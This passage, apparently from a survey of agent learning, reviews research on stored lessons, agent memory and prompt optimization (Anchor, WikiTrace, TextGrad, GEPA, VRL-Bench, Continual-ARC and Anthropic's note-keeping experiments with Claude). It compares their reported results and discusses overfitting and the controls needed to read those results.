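The systems described so far store a lesson because a model finds it plausible. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the failures this can cause. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with stored lessons failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without them. Another model looked for the causes and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. Of these cases, the lesson was wrong in 70 and did not apply to the task in 41. The agent misused a valid lesson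 in 45 and overlooked a better one in 28.

Two systems from November 2026 try to prevent such failures. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, test each lesson before it enters the bank. After an attempt, their system, Anchor, has the model pick out up to five important decisions, rate each as good or bad in hindsight and write a lesson about it. Anchor then goes back to that decision and calculates the model's action probabilities twice, without the lesson (*P*) and with it (*P*′). The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

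$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar{P}) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, \bar{P}), \qquad \bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P')$$

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *M* is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and can be at most 1 bit. A lesson must reach 0.12 bits if it is about a bad decision and 0.05 bits if it is about a good one.

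The change must also be in the right direction. A lesson about a good decision must make that action more likely and leave it as the model's first choice, while a lesson about a bad decision must make the action less likely or put another action first.

The Reflexion agent had both the mug and the lamp at desk 1 but went elsewhere to look for a lamp. Suppose the model gave "go" a probability of 80% and "use" 20% at that moment. A lesson that changes these to 30% and 70% produces a shift of 0.19 bits in the right direction, so Anchor keeps it. A lesson that only lowers "go" to 70% produces a shift of 0.01 bits and is not worth storing. Anchor rejects any lesson that makes "go" more likely, however large the shift.

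Yin and colleagues built a bank from 200 ALFWorld tasks and tested it on 402 others, using the frozen model Qwen3.5-27B:

| Lessons kept | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2 |
| All | 73.4 |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9 |
| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement over keeping everything came from the check on direction, and the final bank had 41% fewer entries. The best competing memory system reached 92.5%, and ReasoningBank 80.3%. On WebShop, Anchor's average reward was 73.5 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for ReasoningBank and 46.0 for the agent without memory.

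Anchor checks a lesson only at the decision it came from, and relies on the model's own hindsight about whether that decision was good. In ALFWorld, it compares only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it cannot detect a lesson that sends the agent to desk 1 instead of desk 2. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer.

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, stores every lesson and lets the agent check it when using it. Each lesson links to a summary of the attempt behind it and to the full transcript. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context and is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. In one ALFWorld case, ExpeL produced a rule that a lamp task was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The original transcript contradicted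 the rule, but an agent that had only the rule followed it and failed.

On eight sets of test tasks, the average score was 79.5% without memory, 80.3% with ExpeL, 81.7% with ReasoningBank and 90.2% with WikiTrace. Without the links between its lessons, WikiTrace scored 87.0%, so most of its gain came from the lessons. More than half of WikiTrace's gain over no memory came from two sets of Minecraft crafting tasks.

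The links helped most on tasks that the agent usually failed without memory. Compared with rerunning the agent without memory, the lessons alone raised the success rate on these tasks by 27 percentage points, and the linked lessons raised it by 35. The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5%. Some of these failures are due to chance, since a rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the time. Failures that the judging model attributed to wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. The linked version also included the instruction to check doubtful lessons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of the reminder to use it.

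## Prompt optimization from language-model feedback

ACE can build a playbook from training tasks and keep editing it while the agent works. In *prompt optimization*, a program first improves a prompt on practice tasks, and the agent then uses that prompt without further changes.

The procedure resembles weight training, except that the parameter is a text. Let *p* be the prompt, θ the frozen weights, *x* a task and *m* whatever the scorer needs to know about it, such as the correct answer. For a frozen model, the goal that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out becomes

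$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi_\theta(x; p),\, m)\big] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ attempts}$$

where Φ is the agent's output and μ gives it a score between 0 and 1.

Nobody can measure the average score over every possible task, so designers divide the tasks they have into three sets. The optimizer reads transcripts and answers from the *training set* and proposes edits to the prompt. It receives only scores from the *validation set* and uses them to choose which prompt to keep. Designers use the *test set* only once the prompt is final. Suppose the sneaker buyer starts with the prompt "Buy what the user describes" and often gets the colour wrong on training instructions. The optimizer might add "Select every option the user names before you press Buy" and keep this sentence if the validation score rises.

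### Early methods

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. The method runs a prompt on a batch of 64 examples, then shows a language model four errors at a time and asks what in the prompt could have caused them. The model's answer is the "gradient". A second call edits the prompt to fix the flaw, and a third rewords the edited prompt to produce more candidates.

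Testing every candidate on all the data would take too much computation, so ProTeGi uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses a prompt to test on a random example. The four prompts that look best go into the next round. On four classification tasks, ProTeGi outperformed the original prompts by an average of 15.3%, but it outperformed a search that only reworded prompts by 3.9%, so diagnosing errors accounted for a small part of the gain.

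In OPRO, the method of *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), the optimizing model is given a few example problems and a list of earlier prompts with their scores, and it proposes new prompts without a diagnosis step. In an example from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which examines the limits of small models in this role, "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. OPRO puts scored attempts in context, as Song and colleagues do, except that each attempt is a prompt.

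Many systems make several model calls, each with its own prompt. *DSPy* (2023) lets a programmer write such a system as a program of modules and have a compiler generate the prompts. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) added an optimizer, MIPRO, that searches for instructions and worked examples together. MIPRO learns to predict which combinations will score well, so it needs fewer attempts. It beat the alternatives on five of seven programs.

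### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

When a system that makes several language-model calls fails, the optimizer has to identify which prompt caused the failure. The same problem arises with the layers of a neural network, where backpropagation solves it by passing derivatives back from the output. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) passes back written criticism instead.

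Take a system that counts things in two calls. The first follows prompt *P* and makes a list *L* from the question. The second reads the list and gives an answer *A*. The question is how many vegetables somebody has who owns two potatoes, a chair, an onion and three cabbages. The first call lists "potatoes, onion, cabbages", and the second answers 3. TextGrad would then work backwards:

1. An evaluation *E* compares the answer with the correct one, 6. A model reads it and criticises *A* for counting kinds of vegetable instead of vegetables.
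2. A model reads *L*, *A* and that criticism, and explains how a better list would have helped. The list should give the quantity of each item.
3. A model reads *P*, *L* and the criticism of the list, and explains how to improve the prompt. It should ask for quantities.
4. A last call rewrites *P* as "List each vegetable with its quantity".

In the notation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, steps 2 and 3 are

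$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial L} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(L,\, A,\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial A}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial P} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(P,\, L,\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial L}\Big)$$

Each fraction stands for a piece of text, though it is written like a derivative, and ∇_LLM stands for a call to a language model. If several later calls use the same text, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. It does the same for a batch of examples, concatenating the criticism from each.

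Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, with three training examples in each of 12 rounds. They kept a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. On a counting task like the one above, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, and the final prompt did include an instruction to list each item with its quantity. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, the same score that DSPy reached by adding eight worked examples.

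The chain of criticisms is not always worth the extra calls. Melcer and colleagues compared it with a single call that reads the evaluation and rewrites the prompt. For standalone prompts, the chain was clearly better on one of three benchmarks, a set of puzzles about who is lying. They found no significant difference on the other two.

TextGrad can also revise a single answer instead of a prompt. On hard programming problems, five rounds of revision raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23% to 36%, compared with 31% for Reflexion. Each revised program is specific to its problem, so nothing carries over to the next one.

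### GEPA: a pool of prompts

TextGrad improves one prompt step by step and can get stuck if no small edit helps. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts and can return to any promising one. It starts with the original prompt, scores it on every validation example and then repeats these steps until it has used up its attempts:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool. If the system has several modules, take them in turn and change only one module's prompt.
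2. Run the system on three training tasks. Record the transcripts, the scores and any text the scorer produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Have a language model read all this and write new instructions for the module.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it if the average score does not rise.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

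At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, but during the search it uses a different rule to choose which prompt to edit. The table shows invented rewards for four prompts on four shopping instructions.

| Prompt | Sneakers | Lamp | Teapot | Make-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
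| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

GEPA considers only A, B and C, the prompts with the best score on at least one example. It drops C because A does at least as well on every example. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with 1/4, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. B has a poor average, but it must contain something about make-up that the others lack, and an edit may add the information in A. GEPA never edits D, since it is not best on any example, but would return D if the search stopped here.

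On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule led to an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always editing the prompt with the highest average. The latter search tended to find one good edit early and then fail to improve on it in the remaining attempts.

A variant of GEPA also merges two lineages of prompts when each has improved a different module. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 67.0 to 68.7 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 61.3 to 57.6. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging happened at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B.

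### GEPA against weight training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which updated Qwen3 8B's weights using 24,000 attempts per task. The tasks included HoVer, IFBench and PUPA. In HoVer, the system must find the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers obey precise constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the system must use an untrusted outside model's help without leaking personal information to it.

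| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Average of these four | 48.8 | 51.1 | 61.3 |
| Average with two mathematics sets added | – | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covered only the first four tasks and reported that GEPA led GRPO by an average of 10 points. The latest version adds the AIME 2025 competition and a set of mathematics problems from LiveBench, and the average lead falls to 6 points. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME 2025 and, judging by the averages, led by about 2.5 points across the two mathematics sets.

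The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer" attempts than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over a whole run, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts, about 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts were used only to score candidates on the validation set. On the four original tasks, GEPA found its best prompts after 79 to 737 training attempts.

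GEPA also received more information per attempt. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback named the relevant documents the system had missed, whereas GRPO received a single number. GEPA is designed to use such feedback, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning through text from the benefit of having more information. GEPA's lead was also largest on the two tasks with this feedback.

GRPO may have been weak here, since 24,000 attempts raised its score by only one point on HotpotQA and lowered it by one on IFBench. In the paper's first version, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights. The latest version includes a run on a shorter form of HoVer in which GRPO could change all the weights, and GEPA led by about as much. Agrawal and colleagues still expect weight training to work better when attempts are plentiful.

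### Overfitting

An optimized prompt can overfit to its practice tasks by including details specific to them. GEPA prompts the reflecting model for niche facts about the task as well as general strategies. One finished prompt for HotpotQA includes a sample search for the population of Madeira in 2011, which will seldom be useful again.

Selection is another problem because it favours lucky prompts. Suppose an optimizer writes 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 50%. If it tests each on 30 validation examples, the best will score about 67%. With 300 examples, the best will score about 55%.

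In *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios et al., 2026), GEPA made an agent worse. GPT-5.4 Nano's score on AppWorld's standard test tasks fell from 81.5% with the starting prompt to 76.2% with GEPA's, and its score on the harder tasks fell from 75.8% to 66.7%. GEPA always keeps the starting prompt in its pool of candidates, so the prompt it returned must have scored at least as well on the 56 validation tasks. GEPA ran on its lightest setting, and a longer search with more validation tasks might have done better. On the study's other two benchmarks, GEPA raised scores by 3 to 9 points.

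IFBench gives some indication of how well lessons generalize, because its test set contains only constraints that never occur in training. GEPA gained 1.7 points there with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 mini, far less than on HotpotQA. Some of the improvements an optimizer finds may not come from the training tasks. When Melcer and colleagues asked a model to improve a prompt without showing it any examples, accuracy rose on two of their three benchmarks. Feedback from training examples added a significant further gain on only one of those two.

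Overfitting can also be intentional. To write fast programs for an AMD chip, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA the same tasks for training and validation, and kept the best program it found for each. With up to ten revisions, GPT-4o's programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. GEPA's search raised this to 30.5%. A single prompt from the search, used for every task, reached 26.9%, so most of the gain did not require a separate prompt for each program.

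### Do lessons from failures help on new tasks?

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, separate the ability to follow good advice from the ability to produce it, since a low score can hide either one. They tested two frozen 7-billion-parameter models on TextWorldExpress, a collection of eight kinds of text game. Rules of 15 to 38 words, written by people for each kind of game, raised the average success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could use good advice.

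Rules that the models wrote from their own transcripts did not reliably help. Agents did 3.8 percentage points better with rules from a model that saw every step of its attempts than with rules from a model that saw only a summary, but still 1.9 points worse than with the original prompt. In another test, the model compared two different actions taken from the same state. This comparison shows more clearly which decision mattered, but agents with the resulting rules still did 1.3 points worse than with the original prompt.

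Ray and Goyal also ran the official version of GEPA, with 24 training tasks and 32 validation tasks per model. After 642 attempts in all, success on new games was 20.0%, versus 18.8% with the original prompt. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to +5.6 points, which is consistent with no benefit but also with a gain as large as the human rules gave. The same small model both played and reflected, which probably put GEPA at a disadvantage. One of its prompts advised the agent to use a crowbar or ask another agent for help, neither of which the games allow.

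Learning may have failed because most of the rules were poor. Ray and Goyal read 32 of them and judged only seven to be usable strategies grounded in the game. Nine were too vague to change an action, and the rest were wrong, unusable or tied to details of one game, such as a particular room. Validation used eight games per model and kind of game and did not filter the rules well. It accepted one that cut success at finding a coin from 5 games in 20 to 1 in 20.

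### Batch size, sampling and optimizer state

If editing a text is a kind of training, the standard remedies for unstable training may help. Vassilyev and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of ACE that reads one failed transcript, writes a diagnosis and edits the playbook, 30 times over. The playbook then stays fixed for the test. They added one change at a time:

- *Batching*: each edit draws on three failures instead of one.
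- *Failure replay*: half of the tasks in a batch come from earlier failures, until the agent has solved them several times in a row or has failed so often that they look hopeless.
- *Grouped attempts*: the agent tries each task three times, so that the reflecting model can compare a success with a failure.
- *Optimizer state*: a running record of past edits and the reasons for them goes to the editing model. It serves the same purpose as momentum in weight training, which averages recent gradients so that one odd batch cannot reverse the direction.
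- *Structured diagnosis*: the reflecting model has to decide whether a failure was due to chance, to a gap in the playbook or to a task beyond the agent.

Claude Opus 4.6 did the reflecting and editing for two smaller agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. BrowseComp+ is a web research benchmark, and in RewardBench2 the agent picks the best of several answers. The scores are percentages averaged over both agents and, for AppWorld, over both sets of test tasks.

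| Method | AppWorld | BrowseComp+ | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 74.9 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
| GEPA | 72.1 | 42.0 | 77.9 |
| Basic loop | 80.0 | 43.7 | 71.0 |
| With batching | 82.6 | 39.8 | 73.3 |
| With failure replay | 80.5 | 43.7 | 72.9 |
| With grouped attempts | 81.7 | 44.7 | 79.7 |
| With optimizer state | 81.5 | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| With structured diagnosis | 82.7 | 46.4 | 76.9 |
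| With all changes | 83.5 | 44.3 | 76.1 |

Optimizer state and structured diagnosis helped on all three benchmarks and require no extra attempts. Larger batches helped on AppWorld but hurt on BrowseComp+, where the failures had less in common and the editing model had to reconcile conflicting advice. Flash Lite scored 9.4 points higher on BrowseComp+ when the reflecting model read all three transcripts together and passed on one diagnosis instead of three separate ones.

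The changes also interact. For GPT-5.4 Nano on BrowseComp+, adding failure replay to the basic loop lowered the score from 50.0% to 47.3%, but removing failure replay from the full system lowered it from 51.3% to 33.3%. With 150 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, so many of the smaller differences in the study could be due to chance.

Forgetting is easier to see during training. Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 AppWorld tasks through each run with Flash Lite. In every run, each task was solved by at least one version of the playbook, but no single version solved more than 93% of them. The full system's advantage over the basic loop depended on the starting playbook. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the basic loop reached 44.2% from an empty playbook, while the full system reached 72.4%. From a good starting playbook, the full system was less than one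 point ahead.

### The optimizer as learner

An optimizer that reads transcripts from many four-door rooms can find that the person hiding the prizes prefers the leftmost door and write this into a prompt. The model that follows the prompt does not have those transcripts, so it cannot distinguish advice based on a hundred of them from a guess.

The practice episodes form one learning process, since earlier transcripts determine the edits and the edits change later attempts. The learner is the whole optimizer, which consists of the reflecting model, the stored prompts with their scores and the program that chooses among them. In GEPA, the reflecting model is not the learner by itself, because its weights are frozen and at each step it sees one prompt and three new transcripts, with no record of its previous edits. Anything learned in earlier steps reaches it through the wording of the prompt.

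Learning ends when the prompt is final and resumes only if someone runs the optimizer again on transcripts from the prompt's later use.

The optimizer assigns credit across episodes, but only to the prompt text. GEPA keeps an edit if later attempts score higher with it, and it scores the actions within each attempt only by that attempt's own result. If the sneaker buyer spent a practice attempt pressing unfamiliar buttons, the transcript might give the reflecting model a lot of information about the shop, but the prompt that led to this behaviour would get a lower score.

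## Whether stored lessons do better than another attempt

Papers on agent memory often show the share of solved tasks rising with each attempt, but this share rises for an agent without memory too. Bai and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4o mini up to six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. With Reflexion's written reflections, the share of solved tasks rose from 56.7% after the first attempt to 76.1% after the sixth. Without any memory it rose to 74.6%, so extra attempts account for nearly all of the gain:

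$$\underbrace{76.1 - 56.7}_{\text{total rise: } 19.4} = \underbrace{74.6 - 56.7}_{\text{extra attempts: } 17.9} + \underbrace{76.1 - 74.6}_{\text{reflections: } 1.5}$$

Memory-free retry is the right control when an agent repeats one task. For a series of different tasks, the control is the same agent with its memory wiped before each one. Researchers use versions of the swap test from the four-door room to find out whether the memory's content matters.

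### Six attempts from the same first failure

Bai and colleagues' VRL-Bench, from September 2026, runs existing benchmarks under common rules. Every method starts from the same first attempt, and if that fails, each gets up to five more and stops at the first success. WebShop has 100 shopping instructions, and the agent retries the same instruction on each attempt. MiniWoB has 64 kinds of small web task with ten cases each, and each attempt presents a new variant of the same kind.

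The test covers Reflexion, Dynamic Cheatsheet (a document that a model rewrites after each task) and ACE (a playbook that grows by small additions). The last two normally learn from a series of different tasks, but Bai and colleagues adapted them to learn only from failed attempts at the current case and wiped their memory between cases. The table gives the percentage of cases solved within six attempts. Its last row shows Bai and colleagues' own method.

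| Method | MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, adapted | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE, adapted | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
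| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Reflexion beat retry in four of the six settings, Dynamic Cheatsheet in two and ACE in five. ACE's gains were statistically clear in three settings, and one of its wins was by a single case out of 640. The largest gain among these three methods was Reflexion's 16 percentage points on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano (95% interval 8 to 25), although reflections had not helped on WebShop in the original Reflexion experiments.

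With GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop, all three methods did worse than retry. Dynamic Cheatsheet's 11-point loss is hard to explain by chance, as is its smaller loss with the same model on MiniWoB. Reflexion's 4-point loss could easily be noise because it amounts to only four of the 100 instructions. Even an 8-point gain on the same instructions had an interval from −1 to +17.

These results provide little evidence about how well Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE reuse lessons across tasks, which they were designed to do. The adapted versions also never learned from a success, because each case ended as soon as an attempt succeeded. The comparison equalises the number of attempts but not computing costs, which favours the methods with memory. They make extra model calls to write their lessons, and an agent without memory could have spent that money on more attempts.

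### Withholding reflections at random

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues let the agent write reflections after every failure but hid the reflections before some later attempts. They tested five probabilities of hiding them, from 0 to 1, on the 134 ALFWorld tasks and on 100 HotPotQA questions.

On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections stopped improving after the third attempt. The agent that saw them three times out of four finished highest, at 81.3%. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections was ahead by 1 or 2 points from the second attempt to the fourth, then finished at 49%, against 50% for the agent that never saw them.

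Bai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between following the lesson from a failure and trying something else. The statistical support is weak. In ALFWorld, occasionally hiding reflections beat never hiding them by 5.2 points, but the interval runs from −3.7 to +14.2. The clearest result is that showing reflections three times out of four beat never showing them by 7.1 points, averaged over all six attempts, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3.

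The different schedules also solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, but missed 13 that the agent without them solved. Together, the five schedules solved 49 of the 58 tasks that failed on the first attempt, while the best single schedule solved 33. But five schedules made several times as many attempts as one, so the total would have risen even if all five had been plain retry.

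Reflections did make the agent vary its behaviour. When the agent saw them on ALFWorld, it exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 11% of later attempts, compared with 38% without them. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while 137 of the 704 changed attempts (19%) did. Changing the actions was therefore necessary for success here, but usually not enough.

VEX², the method in the last row of the table, asks a language model to list several strategies after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After the failed purchase of the MN4 make-up foundation, it assigned three of the five remaining attempts to trying a different product, two to checking the options of the current one and none to repeating the purchase. VEX² beat retry in all six settings, and the gain was statistically clear in the four without GLM-4.7-FlashX. It differed from the other methods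 more in this consistency than in its lead over the next-best result, which was only 1 to 2 points in four settings.

### Replacing what the memory contains

In a study that appeared at ICML 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents rely on their memory, using four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give the agent both past transcripts and distilled lessons, while ReasoningBank gives it only lessons. G-Memory serves several agents that work together.

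The researchers emptied the transcripts but kept their headings, shuffled the steps, or substituted transcripts from unrelated tasks. Performance fell on most tasks, and emptying or substituting the transcripts often lowered it about as much as removing them. For lessons, they also used garbled text and meaningless characters, but most of these changes made little difference. The pattern was the same in six versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even though the larger ones wrote their own lessons, which should have been better.

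Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations:

- *The lessons are weak.* Many are vague, or they describe a page or a workflow that differs from the one the agent is facing.
- *The model gives them little weight.* A method that estimates how much each part of the prompt influences the output gave lessons a low score in ALFWorld. Old transcripts had a moderate influence, and the current episode dominated in the later layers of the network.
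- *The task does not require them.* On questions about facts, the model may already know enough. Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set of multi-step questions correctly with its memory intact and 63 to 65% with any part of it damaged, including the transcripts.

Agents may still be using their lessons. Success rates can stay level while behaviour changes, if a lesson helps on some tasks and hurts on others. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet also present lessons next to the kind of transcripts they came from. Garbling a lesson has little effect if the agent can find the same information in those transcripts, even if it would have used the lesson without them. A lesson can also have little influence on average but a large effect on the one decision where it applies.

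Zhao and colleagues' own analysis of WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them suggests that agents did use the lessons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, they attributed 45% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal, 32% to false assumptions about the page and 23% to conclusions the agent drew without checking. Some of these failures must be due to chance, because an agent does not solve the same tasks on every run. In the rest, the lessons did harm, so the agent must have read them.

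ReasoningBank did about as well on web tasks when its lessons were replaced with nonsense. Retained transcripts can't explain this result, because ReasoningBank has none. Its benefit on these tasks may come from having some text where the lessons go, or from a change in how the model approaches the task. But Anchor gained a lot in ALFWorld from filtering its lessons, which suggests that their content can matter a great deal.

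### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents save what they will need when a familiar task comes back. Each task is a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees a grid and a label for the rule, and has to produce the right output. It can request worked examples or submit answers. The penalty is 1 point for each example or wrong answer and 16 points for an unsolved puzzle. The 200 puzzles use 25 rules, and each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid.

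Afterwards, the agent's memory is frozen for two tests, one with new grids for the same 25 rules and one with 100 unfamiliar rules. If *U* is the average cost with memory and *U*₀ the cost for the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

An agent that spends 3 points per puzzle with memory and 4 without it saves 25%. This measure can detect learning in an agent that already solves nearly every puzzle, because it can still learn to need fewer examples.

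The main experiments used prime-agent, one of several *harnesses* (programs that give a model tools, files and a memory). Lenton and colleagues compared it with two simpler systems. The first stores every example the model has bought and shows it again for free. The second also stores a tested Python program for each rule and runs it when that rule comes up again.

| System | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, unfamiliar rules |
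|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, agent decides what to store | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Harness with expert guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Stored examples | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Stored examples and programs | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

The 0.25 for GLM comes from three runs. The paper also gives 0.12 for the same agent, with an interval that includes zero. By either figure, an agent that managed its own memory saved less than a program that just kept old examples.

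The main problem was retrieval rather than GLM's notes. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six entries per puzzle and chose them before the next puzzle was known. GLM received the right rule on 40 of 154 returns.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, three harnesses failed in different ways. Prime-agent kept a note only if the model marked it as global, which the model never did. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not reduce costs. Openclaw never moved anything into long-term memory. None of the three kept the examples the model had paid for, although the model had been told that tasks would return and that examples cost points.

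Lenton and colleagues then told the agents after every puzzle to store anything that might help later. GPT-6 Luna now saved 0.42 in prime-agent but showed no clear benefit in the other two harnesses, and Qwen showed no clear benefit either. More specific guidance worked better. It told the agent to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, store it and reuse it. GPT-6 Luna then saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. The small Qwen model saved 0.34, but only when GLM wrote its notes and both models had this more specific guidance.

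The guidance in effect gave the agents a human answer to what they should store, so these results are stronger evidence that agents can use a good memory than that they can build one. The models were also fairly small, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills did not load during the runs, which may have disadvantaged it.

No harness produced measurable savings on unfamiliar rules, even with guidance. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves produced savings of 0.57 on familiar rules and 0.29 on unfamiliar ones. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside it but 31 in a plain loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52.

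### What Claude models choose to keep

Anthropic's November 2026 study of agent memory gives its models more freedom. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, describes an experiment in which Claude answers a series of questions about a database. After each attempt, Claude learns the correct answer and can write notes. It starts the next question with only those notes.

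Older and newer models kept very different notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses in loose files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 mostly wrote rules, with the evidence for each, and warnings about mistakes. With memory, the still newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5, but they scored slightly higher without it, so memory helped them a little less.

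Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory for both models. VRL-Bench imposes much the same restriction, which is another reason to expect memory to do better outside that benchmark.

Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. A prompt to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) reports that an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when it was given more explicit instructions. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without being told. In an experiment, garbling the notes of a model like Sonnet 4.6 would have little effect because the model often wouldn't have opened them.

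In another test, Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files, plus one summary file, and four badges. 机器之心 links Fable 5's progress to storing only plans and tested rules and leaving out what the screen already shows. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much its tidier notes contributed. Sonnet 3.7 clearly lost time to its notes, though. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game.

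One of Fable 5's rules shows why a lesson should be compared with another attempt made without it. After seven failed throws at a weak Pokémon, Claude changed the timing of its button presses, caught it on the next throw and wrote down the new timing as a remedy. Catching a Pokémon is partly luck, so an eighth throw with the old timing might have worked too.

Anthropic ran a more direct comparison using a folder with a false note about which side of a mountain a building was on. With the false note, Claude fell back to an earlier part of the route three times and never reached the next city. In a second run, Claude started from the same folder after checking it against the session records and correcting the note, and it reached the city. Using the same folder isolates the effect of the correction, but each version was run only once.

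Instructions about what to keep also mattered when Claude summarised a set of contracts. Its first summary covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Claude then reviewed its failures and rewrote its instructions to give each contract a separate page and quote the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the new summary covered all 57. Claude revised the instructions after failing on these same contracts, so the result does not show how well they would work on others.

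The database experiment comes from a public benchmark. Its leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, suggests that elaborate memory is not always worth its price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 0.241 both with plain in-context learning, which cost about $30, and in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which cost about $39.

### The published gains

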